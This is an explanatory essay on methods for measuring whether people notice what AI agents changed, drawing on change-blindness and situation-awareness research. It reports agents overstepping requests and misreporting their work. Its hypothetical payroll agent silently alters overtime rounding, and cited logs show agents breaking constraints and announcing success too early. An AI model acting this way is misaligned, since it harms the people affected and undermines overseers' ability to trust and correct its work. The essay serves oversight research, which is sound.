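# Measuring whether people notice what AI agents changed

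## What it means to notice an agent's change

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, reading the results and acting again. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers use one on 33 open issues in software they had already contributed to. The agent searched the code, edited files, ran commands and explained what it had changed and why. Language models now also edit ledgers, reports and other shared records, and the people who keep those records are still responsible for them.

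It matters whether people know what an agent has changed. Researchers can test this directly by showing someone two versions and asking what differs, by asking questions during or after the work, or by planting changes in advance and counting how many a reviewer finds. Asking people whether they noticed everything isn't enough, because they can't report a change they missed and often remain confident after missing one.

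### A payroll program

Suppose a team of three maintains a payroll program. The program puts pay periods that end on the last day of a month in the wrong month, and one of the three asks an agent to fix this. The agent edits six files. Five contain the date fix and the small adjustments that follow from it. The sixth is a helper file that the date code and the overtime code share. There the agent also changes a line that nobody asked it to change, so that the program rounds overtime down to the quarter hour instead of to the nearest one. An employee who works 2 hours and 10 minutes of overtime is now paid for 2 hours instead of 2¼, which is a loss of $7.50 at $30 an hour.

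The program's automated tests use only whole hours, so they still pass. The new rounding is therefore a silent defect, a fault that the visible checks don't catch and that a reviewer can find only by examining the work closely.

The team could find out from the diff, the trace or the agent's summary. A diff shows the old and new versions of a file and marks the lines that the agent added and removed. The trace is the step-by-step record of the agent's searches, edits and commands. The summary is the agent's short account in ordinary language, here perhaps a sentence about a month-end date bug and some updated tests. The diff and the summary usually reach colleagues in a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared version, which a colleague approves or sends back. Kumar and colleagues give an example of how this should go, in which a developer reading an agent's diff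 spots one function call that the agent wrongly changed, rejects that change, and moves on to the other five.

### The stages of noticing

Suppose the colleague approves the payroll change and the new rounding goes in. We can't tell from her approval whether she noticed the rounding. The review page may have collapsed the sixth file, or she may have scrolled past it. She may have seen a coloured line and taken it for part of the date fix. Or she may have fully understood the new rounding and assumed that the pay rules had changed.

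"Noticing" runs together at least seven stages, and the tests read different ones.

| Stage | The reviewer of the payroll change | What reads this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Display | has the overtime line on her screen | Records of what the interface showed |
| Looking | rests her eyes on it | Eye tracking; less surely, records of scrolling and of opened files |
| Registering | knows that something there differs | Change-detection tests that ask "same or different?" |
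| Locating | can point to the line | Change-detection tests that ask for the place |
| Understanding | knows that overtime now rounds down | Questions during the work or after it |
| Judging | thinks this right or wrong | Reviews with seeded changes that ask for faults |
| Acting | comments, restores the line or withholds approval | The same reviews; records of ordinary work |

A seeded change is one that researchers put into the material on purpose, so that they know what there was to notice. When researchers question people during the work, they often use freeze probes, in which they pause the task, hide the display and ask about the current state of the work.

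The stages don't always come in this order. A reviewer may learn about the rounding from the summary and only then look for the line. Still, someone who correctly explains why the new rounding is wrong has almost certainly registered it, while someone who reports nothing could have stopped at any stage. Counting reported faults gives the same score of zero to a reviewer who never opened the file and to one who read the line and took it for company policy. Change-detection tests have the opposite weakness, because a person can point to the altered line without knowing how it affects a payslip. Actions can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejects the whole pull request over its messy date code may keep the old rounding without ever seeing the new one.

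### Awareness in shared work

Researchers encountered much of this problem before AI agents existed, in groupware, software for people who work together through computers. *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware* (Gutwin and Greenberg, 2001) defines workspace awareness as a person's up-to-date knowledge of how someone else is acting in the space they share. It covers where others are working, what they are doing and what they will do next. Gutwin and Greenberg treat it as a special case of situation awareness, a concept from military aviation with three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding them, and predicting what comes next. Unlike pilots, who may have more information than they can absorb, groupware users tend to have too little, because the software transmits only a fraction of what people around a table would see and hear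 of each other.

Workspace awareness is about work in progress. *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces* (Tam and Greenberg, 2006) covers people who come back after hours or weeks away. It defines change awareness as the ability to track what others have altered in the meantime. The first question is "Is anything different since I last looked at the work?", followed by where, who, what, how, when and why. On the payroll team, the person who watches the agent's trace scroll by needs something like workspace awareness, while the third member, back on Monday, needs change awareness.

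Tam and Greenberg's "how" has two parts, and both apply to agents. Process history records how the work changed step by step, roughly as a trace does. Outcome history records only the differences between the initial and final states, as a diff does. An agent that changed the rounding and then changed it back would leave two steps in the trace and nothing in the diff.

They also tell a true story in which an office approved a change without noticing it. In the Canadian town of Canmore, developers and the town's administrative office passed a subdivision plan back and forth, revising it each time. In one version the developers added a gate across the main entrance. The office approved that version, and the oversight came to light only after the gate was built and the town was arguing about it. Staff said the change was visually small, in a complex plan with many other changes. The developers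 insisted that they had told a staff member.

Tam and Greenberg suggest in the same framework that viewing a change without objecting implies acceptance. Teams could hardly get work done without some convention like this, but it is a poor measure of noticing. The evidence often shows only that someone opened a file, and even evidence that they looked, as the Canmore office did at the plan, doesn't show that they judged the change.

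### Why changes go unnoticed

*Change blindness and inattentional blindness* (Jensen, Yao and colleagues, 2011) defines change blindness as the failure to notice an obvious change. Rensink explains that classic experiments produce it by making the change during an eye movement or a flash of the display. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice an unexpected item in plain view. Noticing such an item does not require comparing the current view with an earlier one.

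A team member who rereads the helper file without a diff has to remember the old rounding rule, and so risks change blindness. A diff shows the old rule, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember it, but a reviewer concentrating on the date lines can still miss a brightly marked overtime line.

Some of an agent's decisions never appear in the diff. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) sorts the AI choices that escape people's notice, starting with invisible ones. Its example is a spam filter. Users can see junk that reaches the inbox and easily fix the mistake, but they may never learn that a real message went to the spam folder. In the payroll case, if the year-end report had the same date bug and the agent left it alone, the diff would not show that decision.

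Other choices, such as the overtime line, are visible but hard to notice because they are small and outside the reader's focus. People don't recognise still others as choices, because they look like the only option. If the agent's fix counts a pay period by its closing date, the team may assume that is how pay periods work, although the opening date would also have worked.

A recent experiment comes close to this last case. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and participants did not know about this assignment. They chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards they recalled most of their decisions accurately, but only 15% mentioned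 the agent in any of their justifications. They would therefore have scored well on a test of what changed, even though most of their accounts left out the agent's influence. This doesn't prove that they were unaware of the influence, since people can know where an idea came from without mentioning it.

Glassman and colleagues list two further kinds that fall later in the chain: choices that people notice but cannot make sense of, and choices that they could understand but do not bother to consider, such as another update to terms and conditions. They argue from examples and do not measure how common any of the five kinds is. Their central point, that an undo button helps only people who have noticed there is something to undo, holds regardless of how common each kind is.

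### How much there is to miss

Noticing matters mainly because agents also change things people didn't ask them to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this damage with round trips, in which a model receives an editing instruction and then its inverse. For instance, the model splits an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merges the files back in date order. A perfect editor would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference in substance counts as damage. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not. Laban and colleagues ran ten round trips in a row, or twenty edits, with 19 models and 52 kinds of professional document.

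By the end, the three frontier models had lost an average of about a quarter of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about half. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, finished at 80.9%. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models losing almost none of it.

The damage is harder for a reviewer to catch than the average suggests, because it is concentrated in a few edits. About 80% of the loss came from single round trips that lost 10 points or more, between others that left the document nearly intact. Gemini 3.1 Pro had such a failure on the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and at least once in ten round trips in 38.1%. A reviewer could therefore find several edits clean and start checking less carefully just before the bad one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly kept it and got it wrong. Wrong content can be harder to notice, because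 a wrong figure takes the place of the right one, while missing content at least makes the document shorter.

No people took part in these simulations, so the figures measure how much damage there was to notice, not how much of it people missed. The figures also go out of date quickly. The final score rose from 14.7% for a GPT model of November 2024 to 71.5% for one of March 2026, and newer models presumably do less damage.

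In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories. They used a language model to extract episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and kept 16,118 of these episodes. The agent broke an explicit constraint in 38.33% of them, misreported its own work in 22.58% (typically by announcing success too early), and went beyond the request in 10.20%, as the payroll agent did. These categories can overlap. Most logs end without showing whether anyone corrected the problem. Among the cases where they do, the agent corrected it after the developer objected in 91.49% and on its own in 2.99%.

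An episode enters Tang and colleagues' data only if the developer objected in the chat, so nearly all of the 16,118 episodes are ones that somebody noticed. The payroll team's new rounding, once approved without comment, would not appear in such a dataset. These percentages therefore don't measure how often agents misbehave, because the number of unnoticed episodes is unknown.

Agents also don't seem to make stray edits everywhere. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) compares agents' patches with developers' fixes for the same problems.

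On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer did, but most of the extra lines were in tests. Outside test files the ratio was 1.09, and the share of code that the tasks needed was about the same for agents and developers. There may be few unrequested edits like the overtime line, but a reviewer has to search more than twice as many lines to find them.

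### The agent's log as an answer key

To score a test of noticing, researchers must know exactly what changed. The agent's edit log lists every edit it made, and comparing the files before and after also reveals anything its commands altered. For the payroll change, this gives researchers a complete list of altered lines in six files. They can then ask reviewers whether the treatment of overtime changed, in which file, and how many hours the program now pays for 2 hours and 10 minutes. They can also use the list to identify false alarms, such as a reviewer saying that the agent changed the tax table when it did not.

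Researchers still have to decide what counts as one change, since the date fix could be counted as a single item or as forty altered lines. They also need a source other than the log to judge whether a change is right. The log shows that overtime now rounds down, but only someone who knows the team's pay rules can identify that as a fault. The log also has no entry for the year-end report that the agent left unrepaired.

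## Change-detection tests: showing two versions and asking what differs

Researchers who have a full list of an agent's edits can show a reviewer the file before and after those edits and ask what differs. Psychologists have run this kind of test with letters, photographs and map displays since the 1970s, and their procedures also work for code and documents with some adjustments.

All of these procedures hide the moment of change by putting something between the two versions, such as a blank screen or another task. When one picture directly replaces another on a screen, the altered part seems to jump, which draws the viewer's eye to it. The tests remove this signal because someone who returns to a file after an agent has worked on it doesn't get one, unless the software replays the edit as an animated transition.

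### Flicker

In a flicker test, two versions of an image alternate on the screen with a short blank between them until the viewer spots the difference. *To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) introduced the method, using 48 colour photographs of real scenes. One object in each scene changed colour, moved or disappeared between versions. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80. The original appeared twice, then the altered version twice, and this cycle repeated for up to 60 seconds. Viewers pressed a key when they saw the change and then had to describe it, so a lucky key press didn't count.

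Rensink and colleagues had five other people briefly describe each scene beforehand. They classed whatever three or more of them mentioned as central, and whatever none of them mentioned as marginal. The ten viewers needed an average of 7.3 alternations (4.7 seconds) to find a central change and 17.1 (10.9 seconds) to find a marginal one, although the marginal changes were more than 20% larger in area. Some pictures took over 80 alternations. Without the blanks, viewers needed only 1.4 alternations (0.9 seconds) on average, and it no longer mattered whether the change was central.

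Performance hardly improved when Rensink and colleagues gave viewers more time to memorize each picture by showing each version for 560 milliseconds without a break. Viewers found the change much faster if they had first read a word naming the object, which suggests that they could see it well enough through the flicker once they knew where to look. Rensink and colleagues concluded that people see a change only when they are attending to the thing that changes, and that the next view overwrites whatever they weren't attending to.

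The overtime line in the payroll program is marginal in this sense. Five colleagues describing the agent's work would all mention month-end dates, and probably none would mention overtime. A summary that named overtime could help reviewers as the helpful word helped Rensink's viewers. It's less clear how much a summary that named only the dates would hurt, since misleading words slowed Rensink's viewers slightly but not significantly.

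Flicker tests measure how long people take to find a change they know is there, rather than how often they miss it, because nearly everyone finds it eventually.

### One-shot comparison

In a one-shot test, people see the first version once, then a gap, then the second version, and have to say what changed. *Change blindness blindness* (Beck, Levin and Angelone, 2007) used photographs of places such as an office and a dinner table, with 4 to 11 objects in each. The first photograph appeared for two seconds, followed by a white screen for 200 milliseconds and then the second photograph, in which one object had changed into another, such as a clock into a wall hanging. Students wrote down both objects.

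Twenty-three students knew that changes were coming and did 16 trials each. Beck and colleagues asked another 102 students, who did not know about the changes, to search the first photograph for a pair of eyeglasses. There were no eyeglasses in it, so the students had to look over the whole scene. When they pressed a key to answer, they saw the blank and then the second photograph. The experimenter told them only afterward that something had changed.

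| Objects in the photograph | Correct answers, change expected | Correct answers, change not expected |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 65% |
| 7 | 80% | 41% |
| 10 | 50% | 9% |

Across these three sizes, 91% of the students who expected changes got most of their trials right, while 38% of the others got their single trial right. The first figure slightly overstates how well the forewarned students did, because it counts four right answers out of six as a success. The gap is still large at every size in the table.

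The main limit of change-detection tests as evidence about work is that people who expect a change can prepare for it, for example by memorising the first picture as a list of objects. People don't usually memorise a payroll file in case an agent alters it. Tests with forewarned participants show what people can detect when they try, but noticing a change in ordinary work also depends on how much of the earlier version they happen to remember.

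People don't allow for this difference when they predict what they will notice. Beck and colleagues showed other students the same changes, with arrows pointing to them, and asked whether they would have noticed. For expected changes, the predictions were about right: students predicted 71%, and the actual rate was 78%. For unexpected changes, 20 of 24 students predicted that they would notice most of them, more than double the share who actually did. In a second experiment, students who heard about the eyeglasses task in detail still predicted success on 66% of the trials.

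Beck and colleagues also describe a 2000 study by Levin and others, in which people predicted 83% accuracy on changes that only 11% of earlier participants had detected. The people making the predictions were just as confident when they imagined an hour passing between the two views. A reviewer who feels sure she would have spotted a new rounding rule may likewise be quite wrong about her ordinary work, even if she would spot it in a review where she was looking for changes.

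### A change made during an interruption

The change can also happen while something briefly blocks the view or while the person is busy. Attending to an object may not be enough to detect a change in it, which Simons and Ambinder (2005) count as an established finding. People miss the change when a different actor takes over the main part in a film, and even when a different person replaces the one they are talking to.

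In the best-known demonstration, an experimenter with a map stopped pedestrians on the Cornell University campus and asked for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view, the experimenter changed places with one of the carriers, who wore different clothes, had a different voice, and continued asking for directions. Seven of the 15 pedestrians noticed the swap.

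All seven were students of about the experimenters' age, so the experimenters dressed as construction workers and tried again with 12 students. This time only four reported the switch. When the experimenter asked outright, three more said they had noticed it, but they could not describe any difference between the two men. One student who missed the switch said she had simply seen a construction worker. She remembered the category but none of the details, much as a reviewer might remember a changed file only as "some tests".

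For people who work at screens, the interruption is usually another task. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) studied the kind of display that naval command staff watch while talking to others and operating controls. The display held only eight objects of interest, yet on nearly a third of the trials participants needed two or more attempts to pick out the one that had changed. On 15% of the trials, they made three wrong selections and then did no better than chance.

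In *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, Durlach and Chen (2003) found a similar weakness on an even emptier screen. Eighteen students watched an army map that never held more than two icons, one of which never changed. When they saw a change, they clicked a bar and picked the change from a list of 32. They caught every icon that appeared or disappeared, but missed about a quarter of the changes from one vehicle or unit symbol to another. When the old and new symbols looked alike, they caught only 53% of the changes.

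The students occasionally had to do another task, such as sending a message, in windows that covered parts of the map. When an icon changed during such a task or just as its last window closed, detection fell to about half. The students knew that changes were coming and had at most two icons to watch, so neither surprise nor clutter explains the misses.

Durlach and Chen also counted false alarms, which a bare catch rate ignores. Their score was

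(correct detections − false alarms) ÷ (actual changes + false alarms).

A student who catches 9 of 10 changes and reports no changes that didn't happen scores 0.9. Two false alarms would lower the score to 7/12, or 0.58. The paper calls this score "sensitivity", but it differs from d′, which compares a person's answers on changed and unchanged items.

They suggest the display list whatever changed during an interruption, so that operators don't have to work it out from memory. Programmers can already see such a list by opening the diff.

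### Looking at an edit without detecting it

A miss in any of these tests could mean that the person never looked at the changed part. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, recorded where people looked as well as what they concluded. In this online study, 59 participants viewed 60 photographs and judged whether AI had modified each one, while software estimated their gaze from their webcams. Some photographs were untouched, and in the others an AI image generator had replaced one object. The edits were small (5–10% of the picture) or large (25–40%), and plausible or implausible. In one photograph, the small edit turned a dog into a cat or a toaster, and the large one turned a bed into a leather ottoman or a surfboard.

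In the 1,704 trials with an edited photograph, participants looked at the edited region 81% of the time (1,381 trials) but gave the correct answer only about half the time. They often looked at an edit without detecting it.

Size mainly affected where people looked. Participants spent about 60% of their viewing time on large edits and 16% on small ones. Much of this difference arises because a large region catches more glances by chance. When Deng divided viewing time by area, small edits drew more attention for their size than large ones. Plausibility had no detectable effect on where participants looked, but it had the strongest effect on their verdicts. Even when their gaze had reached the edit, they judged plausible edits to be genuine more often than implausible ones. The effect of size on the verdict was weaker and was not significant after Deng corrected for running twelve statistical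 tests.

Deng takes this as evidence of two separate stages: a viewer first has to attend to an edit, then recognise it as wrong. Older research on attention supports the general idea well, but this experiment is a rough test of it. Webcam gaze tracking is imprecise, and when an edit fills a third of the picture, viewers may glance at that area for reasons unrelated to the edit.

More importantly for measuring whether people notice changes, participants never saw the original photographs. They judged whether a single picture looked fake, and a well-rendered cat on a bed shows almost no sign of editing. If they had seen the dog first, detecting the same edit would have depended on memory.

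The closest match in office work is someone who reads the new version of a file without the old one. Unlike an impossible date, an overtime rule that rounds down to the quarter hour gives her no reason to stop and question it, because plenty of employers could have that rule.

### Choice blindness

Experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's own choice or statement for another, suggest that people are often no better at noticing changes to something of their own than to other material. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers asked people to choose between faces and then handed them the one they had rejected. People caught only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made. They caught more when researchers altered their answers to moral and political questions,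 but still only between a third and a half.

Wu tried the same trick with AI text. Fifty online workers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one, a task that AI companies use to collect human preferences for training chatbots. After half of the choices, participants saw one response by itself on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. Four of these ten pages showed the rejected response, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

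One participant had chosen an explanation that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Overall, participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

It would be wrong to call the other 91% blindness. Wu sorted the written justifications by which response they drew on:

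| Justification | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Says that this is not the chosen response | 9% |
| Draws on the response the person really chose | 34.5% |
| Draws on the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly adopted the swapped text as their own. The 34.5% remembered something of their real choice. They may have written from memory without reading the page, or noticed the mismatch and assumed it was a software fault not worth mentioning. Nine participants who raised no objection during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly mentioned it in the justification, so the rate of noticing was at least 9%.

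The participants may not have cared much about their choices either. They agreed with the existing human ratings of the same pairs only 56% of the time, barely above chance. A payroll clerk who had written the old rounding rule herself would probably remember it better than a stranger's answer about Lucifer. Still, the experiment resembles a real situation in which an agent rewrites someone's instructions, shows the new text as that person's own, and asks for approval.

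### What a general warning can show

People may also notice that an AI has changed their words and let the change stand. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 UK adults wrote paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote a version from the writer's notes, rating or full paragraph, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion.

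Writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly, and preferred the AI's version to their own 63% of the time. Separate readers, who didn't know where the paragraphs came from, rated the writers 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when reading the AI versions. Most writers did not want to seem more extreme, rating the acceptability of this at 35 on a scale where 50 meant ambivalent.

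Röttger and colleagues considered whether writers preferred the AI text because they didn't notice the distortions or know that they could occur, or because they knew and accepted them for the sake of clearer prose. To test this, they repeated the task with 669 new writers, most of whom had to click through a message about the AI's effects before they edited and again before they chose. One version warned that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", another mentioned only welcome effects, such as clearer writing, and a third mentioned both. None of the messages reliably changed how often people edited the AI text or preferred it. They concluded that ignorance of possible distortions "seems unlikely" to explain the preference.

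That conclusion covers only half of their first explanation. Writers learned from the warning that AI text can be distorted, but not whether the paragraph they were reading was distorted, or which sentence distorted it. A writer could believe the warning, reread the paragraph, find nothing wrong and keep it. Another could notice the exaggerated sentence but keep it because it was well written. Both would count as unaffected by the warning. Some paragraphs may also have contained no distortion, since the 4.5 points are an average over thousands of paragraphs.

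In a later experiment in the same project, Röttger and colleagues had software choose, from several AI drafts, the one it predicted readers would find closest to the writer's own stance. This roughly halved the exaggeration, and the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. Writers were evidently responding to something in the text, but the selected drafts also made them seem less confident and less clear, so the drop doesn't show that anyone had noticed the exaggeration.

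A change-detection test could distinguish a writer who accepted the AI's change from one who didn't notice it. After the editing, researchers would show each writer their own paragraph beside the AI's, ask whether both take the same position, and have them mark any sentence in the AI's version that goes further than their own. The researchers would then ask whether the writer minds. Someone who marks a sentence and keeps it has accepted the change, while someone who says the positions match hasn't noticed it.

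### Building a test from an agent's edits

Such a test uses pairs of versions, each showing one passage before and after the agent's work. The payroll change supplies several pairs with date edits and one with the overtime line. A single task yields few stray edits, so researchers will need to use several tasks or add seeded changes. The edits should vary in how central and how plausible they are, because the experiments with photographs suggest that both matter. Researchers can easily adapt Rensink's measure of centrality by asking five people who know the program to describe what each file does. Any edited part that none of them mentions counts as marginal.

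Some pairs must be identical, because otherwise a participant who answers "changed" every time gets a perfect score. Rensink and colleagues describe the early experiments with letters and simple figures as having no change in half of the trials, and that's a sensible share here too. Edits that alter only the appearance, such as new indentation, need their own rule. A participant who reports one has seen a real difference, so the report shouldn't count as a false alarm, but it shouldn't count as catching a change in the pay rules either.

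The quarter of a second that flicker allows is too short to read a line of code, so the one-shot method suits text better, with the first version on screen for as long as people need to read it. A 200-millisecond blank between the versions removes the visible jump and leaves the memory fresh. A weekend between them comes closer to what the third member of the payroll team faces on Monday. If both versions stay on the screen together, as in a diff, the test measures only how well participants search, so a good score is no evidence that they would notice the same edit on Monday without the diff.

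Researchers should ask on separate screens whether anything changed, then where, then what, and should not let participants go back, because each question gives away part of the answer to the one before. When asking what changed, they should ask for the old rule as well as the new one, since a participant can work out the new one just by reading the line.

A test that asked only whether something changed would have credited the three students who claimed to have noticed the new construction worker. A reviewer may also correctly sense that something about overtime has changed but be unable to work out the effect, and a test that asked only what changed would miss this.

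Each participant can be surprised only once, because the first question about changes puts them on the lookout for more. Beck and colleagues got 368 answers from 23 students who expected changes, but only one answer from each of the 102 who didn't. In a practical design, participants read the old helper file, do some other task, and then use the new version to answer a colleague's question about overtime pay. The experimenter then asks the surprise question about what changed, and runs the announced trials afterward. If half of the participants get the overtime line as their surprise and the other half get it among the announced trials, the difference between the two groups shows how much it helps to know that something has changed.

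## Questions asked during and after the work: freeze probes and recall tests

Someone can pass a change-detection test without knowing how the change affects a payslip, so researchers also need to test whether people understand a change's effects. Researchers who study pilots and control-room operators test this kind of understanding by stopping people in the middle of a realistic task and asking them what is going on.

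Most of them rely on engineer Mica Endsley's three-level model of situation awareness. At level 1, perception, the colleague reviewing the payroll change knows that the agent edited the helper file. At level 2, comprehension, she knows that the program now rounds everyone's overtime down. At level 3, projection, she foresees that some people will get less overtime pay on their next payslip. None of the levels includes deciding whether the new rule is right, so a reviewer could reach all three and still approve the change.

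### How a freeze probe works

Endsley also devised the best-known freeze-probe test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Preparing a SAGAT test starts with an analysis of what a person needs to know to do the job. *Situational Awareness Prediction for Remote Tower Controllers* describes such an analysis for controllers who run an airport's traffic from a distant room. Before writing questions, the researchers split the handling of a departing aircraft into steps and marked each step as perceiving, understanding or predicting. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, SAGAT questions should be clear, be relevant to the job and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. "Is the agent's work going well?" would be a bad question, because two sensible people could give different answers.

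Participants then work in a simulator. The simulation stops at a moment they can't predict, and the displays go blank or the participants turn away from them. They answer a few questions drawn at random from the full set, guessing if they have to, and then resume the task. The usual advice is to leave the first three to five minutes uninterrupted so that participants have time to understand the situation.

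Freezes happen at random times because participants would otherwise learn when to prepare. If every freeze followed an alarm, they would start memorising the display whenever an alarm sounded. The questions are also chosen at random, because asking only about urgent matters would point participants to the problem they were supposed to find on their own.

Afterwards the researchers compare each answer with the true state at the moment of the freeze. They check facts such as speed against the simulator's records, and might count an answer within 10 miles per hour as correct. Answers about meaning or the future often need to be judged by an expert who had all the information. An unanswered question counts as wrong.

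Studies don't always follow this procedure. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, people in a flight simulator answered 38 questions over six freezes, turning to the right so that they couldn't see the displays. The freezes came at fixed points, after each part of a flight examination, so participants could have learned to expect them. The researchers also combined all the correct answers into one score, which can't show whether someone saw a lot but understood little of it.

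The method also works at a desk. During the military exercise in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's monitor twice a day, and the exercise resumed once they had submitted their answers. This is a fairly close precedent for questioning people who supervise agents from a computer, although the questionnaire times were again fixed in advance.

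### Six questions about the payroll change

Suppose the colleague is reviewing the payroll pull request, and after ten minutes researchers blank the page and ask questions about what the agent changed. They can get most of the correct answers from the agent's log and trace.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which of these has the agent edited: the date code, the shared helper file, the tax table, the payslip layout, the login page? | The date code and the helper file only |
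| Perception | What did the last test run report: all passed, some failed, or no tests run? | All passed |
| Comprehension | How many hours does the program now pay for 2 hours and 10 minutes of overtime? | 2 |
| Comprehension | Whose overtime pay can the edits reduce: nobody's, only that of people whose pay period ends on the last day of a month, or that of anyone who works overtime? | Anyone who works overtime |
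| Projection | Someone on $30 an hour worked 2 hours and 10 minutes of overtime last month and will do the same next month. How will the overtime pay differ? | $7.50 less |
| Projection | After the merge, which of these will still put month-end pay periods in the wrong month: the payslips, the monthly report, the year-end report, or none? | The year-end report |

Each answer scores 1 or 0. To score 1 on the first question, a participant has to sort all five parts correctly, which a random guess would do one time in 32. A guess on a question with three options is right a third of the time, so researchers should compare each score with the guessing rate for that question.

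The open question about 2 hours and 10 minutes is hard to get right by guessing, and a wrong answer can indicate which rule the reviewer knows. A reviewer who answers 2¼ evidently knows the old rule and hasn't taken in the new one, while one who answers 2 hours and 10 minutes probably knows neither.

The log can't supply the answer about the year-end report, so somebody has to run the report or read its code.

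Several of these questions hint at the answers to others. Anyone who has just answered the question about 2 hours and 10 minutes will suspect that overtime changed, so each freeze should contain only one question per topic. The full set also needs questions about things that stayed the same. Researchers in nuclear control rooms ask whether a reading has risen, fallen or stayed the same, and an operator who reports a rise that didn't happen gives a false alarm. A payroll version could ask whether the program now pays more, less or the same for eight hours of sick leave.

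Separate scores for each level are more useful than a total. A reviewer who saw the coloured overtime line but took it for part of the date fix could get both perception questions right and both comprehension questions wrong, and a count of reported faults wouldn't show this.

### Questions with the display still visible

A reviewer usually has the diff in front of her, so testing her from memory may seem unfair. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), researchers ask questions while the display stays visible and the work continues, and they time the answers. Its inventors reasoned that awareness sometimes means knowing where to look. For example, an air traffic controller doesn't need to remember an aircraft's call sign if he can find it at once.

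Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999), in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, tried SPAM and SAGAT on 12 air traffic control instructors, who handled simulated traffic for half an hour under each method. For SPAM, a telephone rang and the experimenter asked a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft was lower. The controllers took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer. They were usually right, so the informative measure was how long they took. For SAGAT, the simulation froze and they answered questions on a laptop, getting fewer right than under SPAM.

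On the payroll team, a SPAM question about 2 hours and 10 minutes of overtime would lead the reviewer to the changed line. She would probably answer correctly whether or not she had already noticed the change. Only her speed could indicate whether she had, and that also depends on how fast she reads and whether the page has collapsed the file. Once she has been asked, the researchers can no longer learn whether she would have found the new rounding by herself. SPAM seems better suited to measuring how quickly someone can find out what an agent did when an employee calls about a payslip.

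### How SAGAT and SPAM compare

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, analysed 243 studies. One of her measures was sensitivity, the share of studies in which a test detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect, such as one between two displays. (This also differs from d′.) Sensitivity was 94% for SAGAT, 64% for SPAM and 73% for other questions asked during the work. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well.

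She also looked at whether the questions disturbed the work. SPAM questions did so in 40% of the studies that examined this, a higher share than for SAGAT. This may be because SAGAT stops the work altogether, while a SPAM participant has to answer questions and control traffic at the same time.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 earlier reviews and gives some of the numbers behind these percentages. The 40% is 6 of 15 studies, while none of 11 studies found that SAGAT hurt performance or raised workload. SAGAT's 94% sensitivity covers only the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, enough participants, and separate analysis of each question or level. Across all 152 studies, it was 85.5%. Endsley was comparing her own method with a rival's, but Moens and colleagues also conclude that SAGAT is currently the best-supported choice.

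A study in which the new display really made no difference would lower the test's sensitivity figure, even though the test had given the right answer. Studies that find the expected difference are also more likely to be published, which raises the figures for both methods. The gap between the methods is therefore probably more reliable than the 94% itself.

Endsley's evidence that the tests predict performance has a more serious problem. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, re-examined 38 of the papers behind it, which reported 241 correlations between awareness and performance. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, which discarded about half. The average fell from 0.46 in her published figures to 0.29 when Bakdash and colleagues included every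 correlation. At 0.29, awareness scores account for only about 8% of the variation in performance.

She had also counted a paper as fully supporting the link if at least one of its correlations was significant. Bakdash and colleagues show how easily a paper can meet that criterion. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single comparison has a 41% chance of reaching significance. With three independent comparisons, the typical number per paper, the chance of at least one significant result is about 80%.

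*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and performance. A team could therefore use freeze probes to choose between two ways of displaying an agent's edits, which requires only averages over many people. But it would be unwise to use one person's score to decide whether to trust her with reviews.

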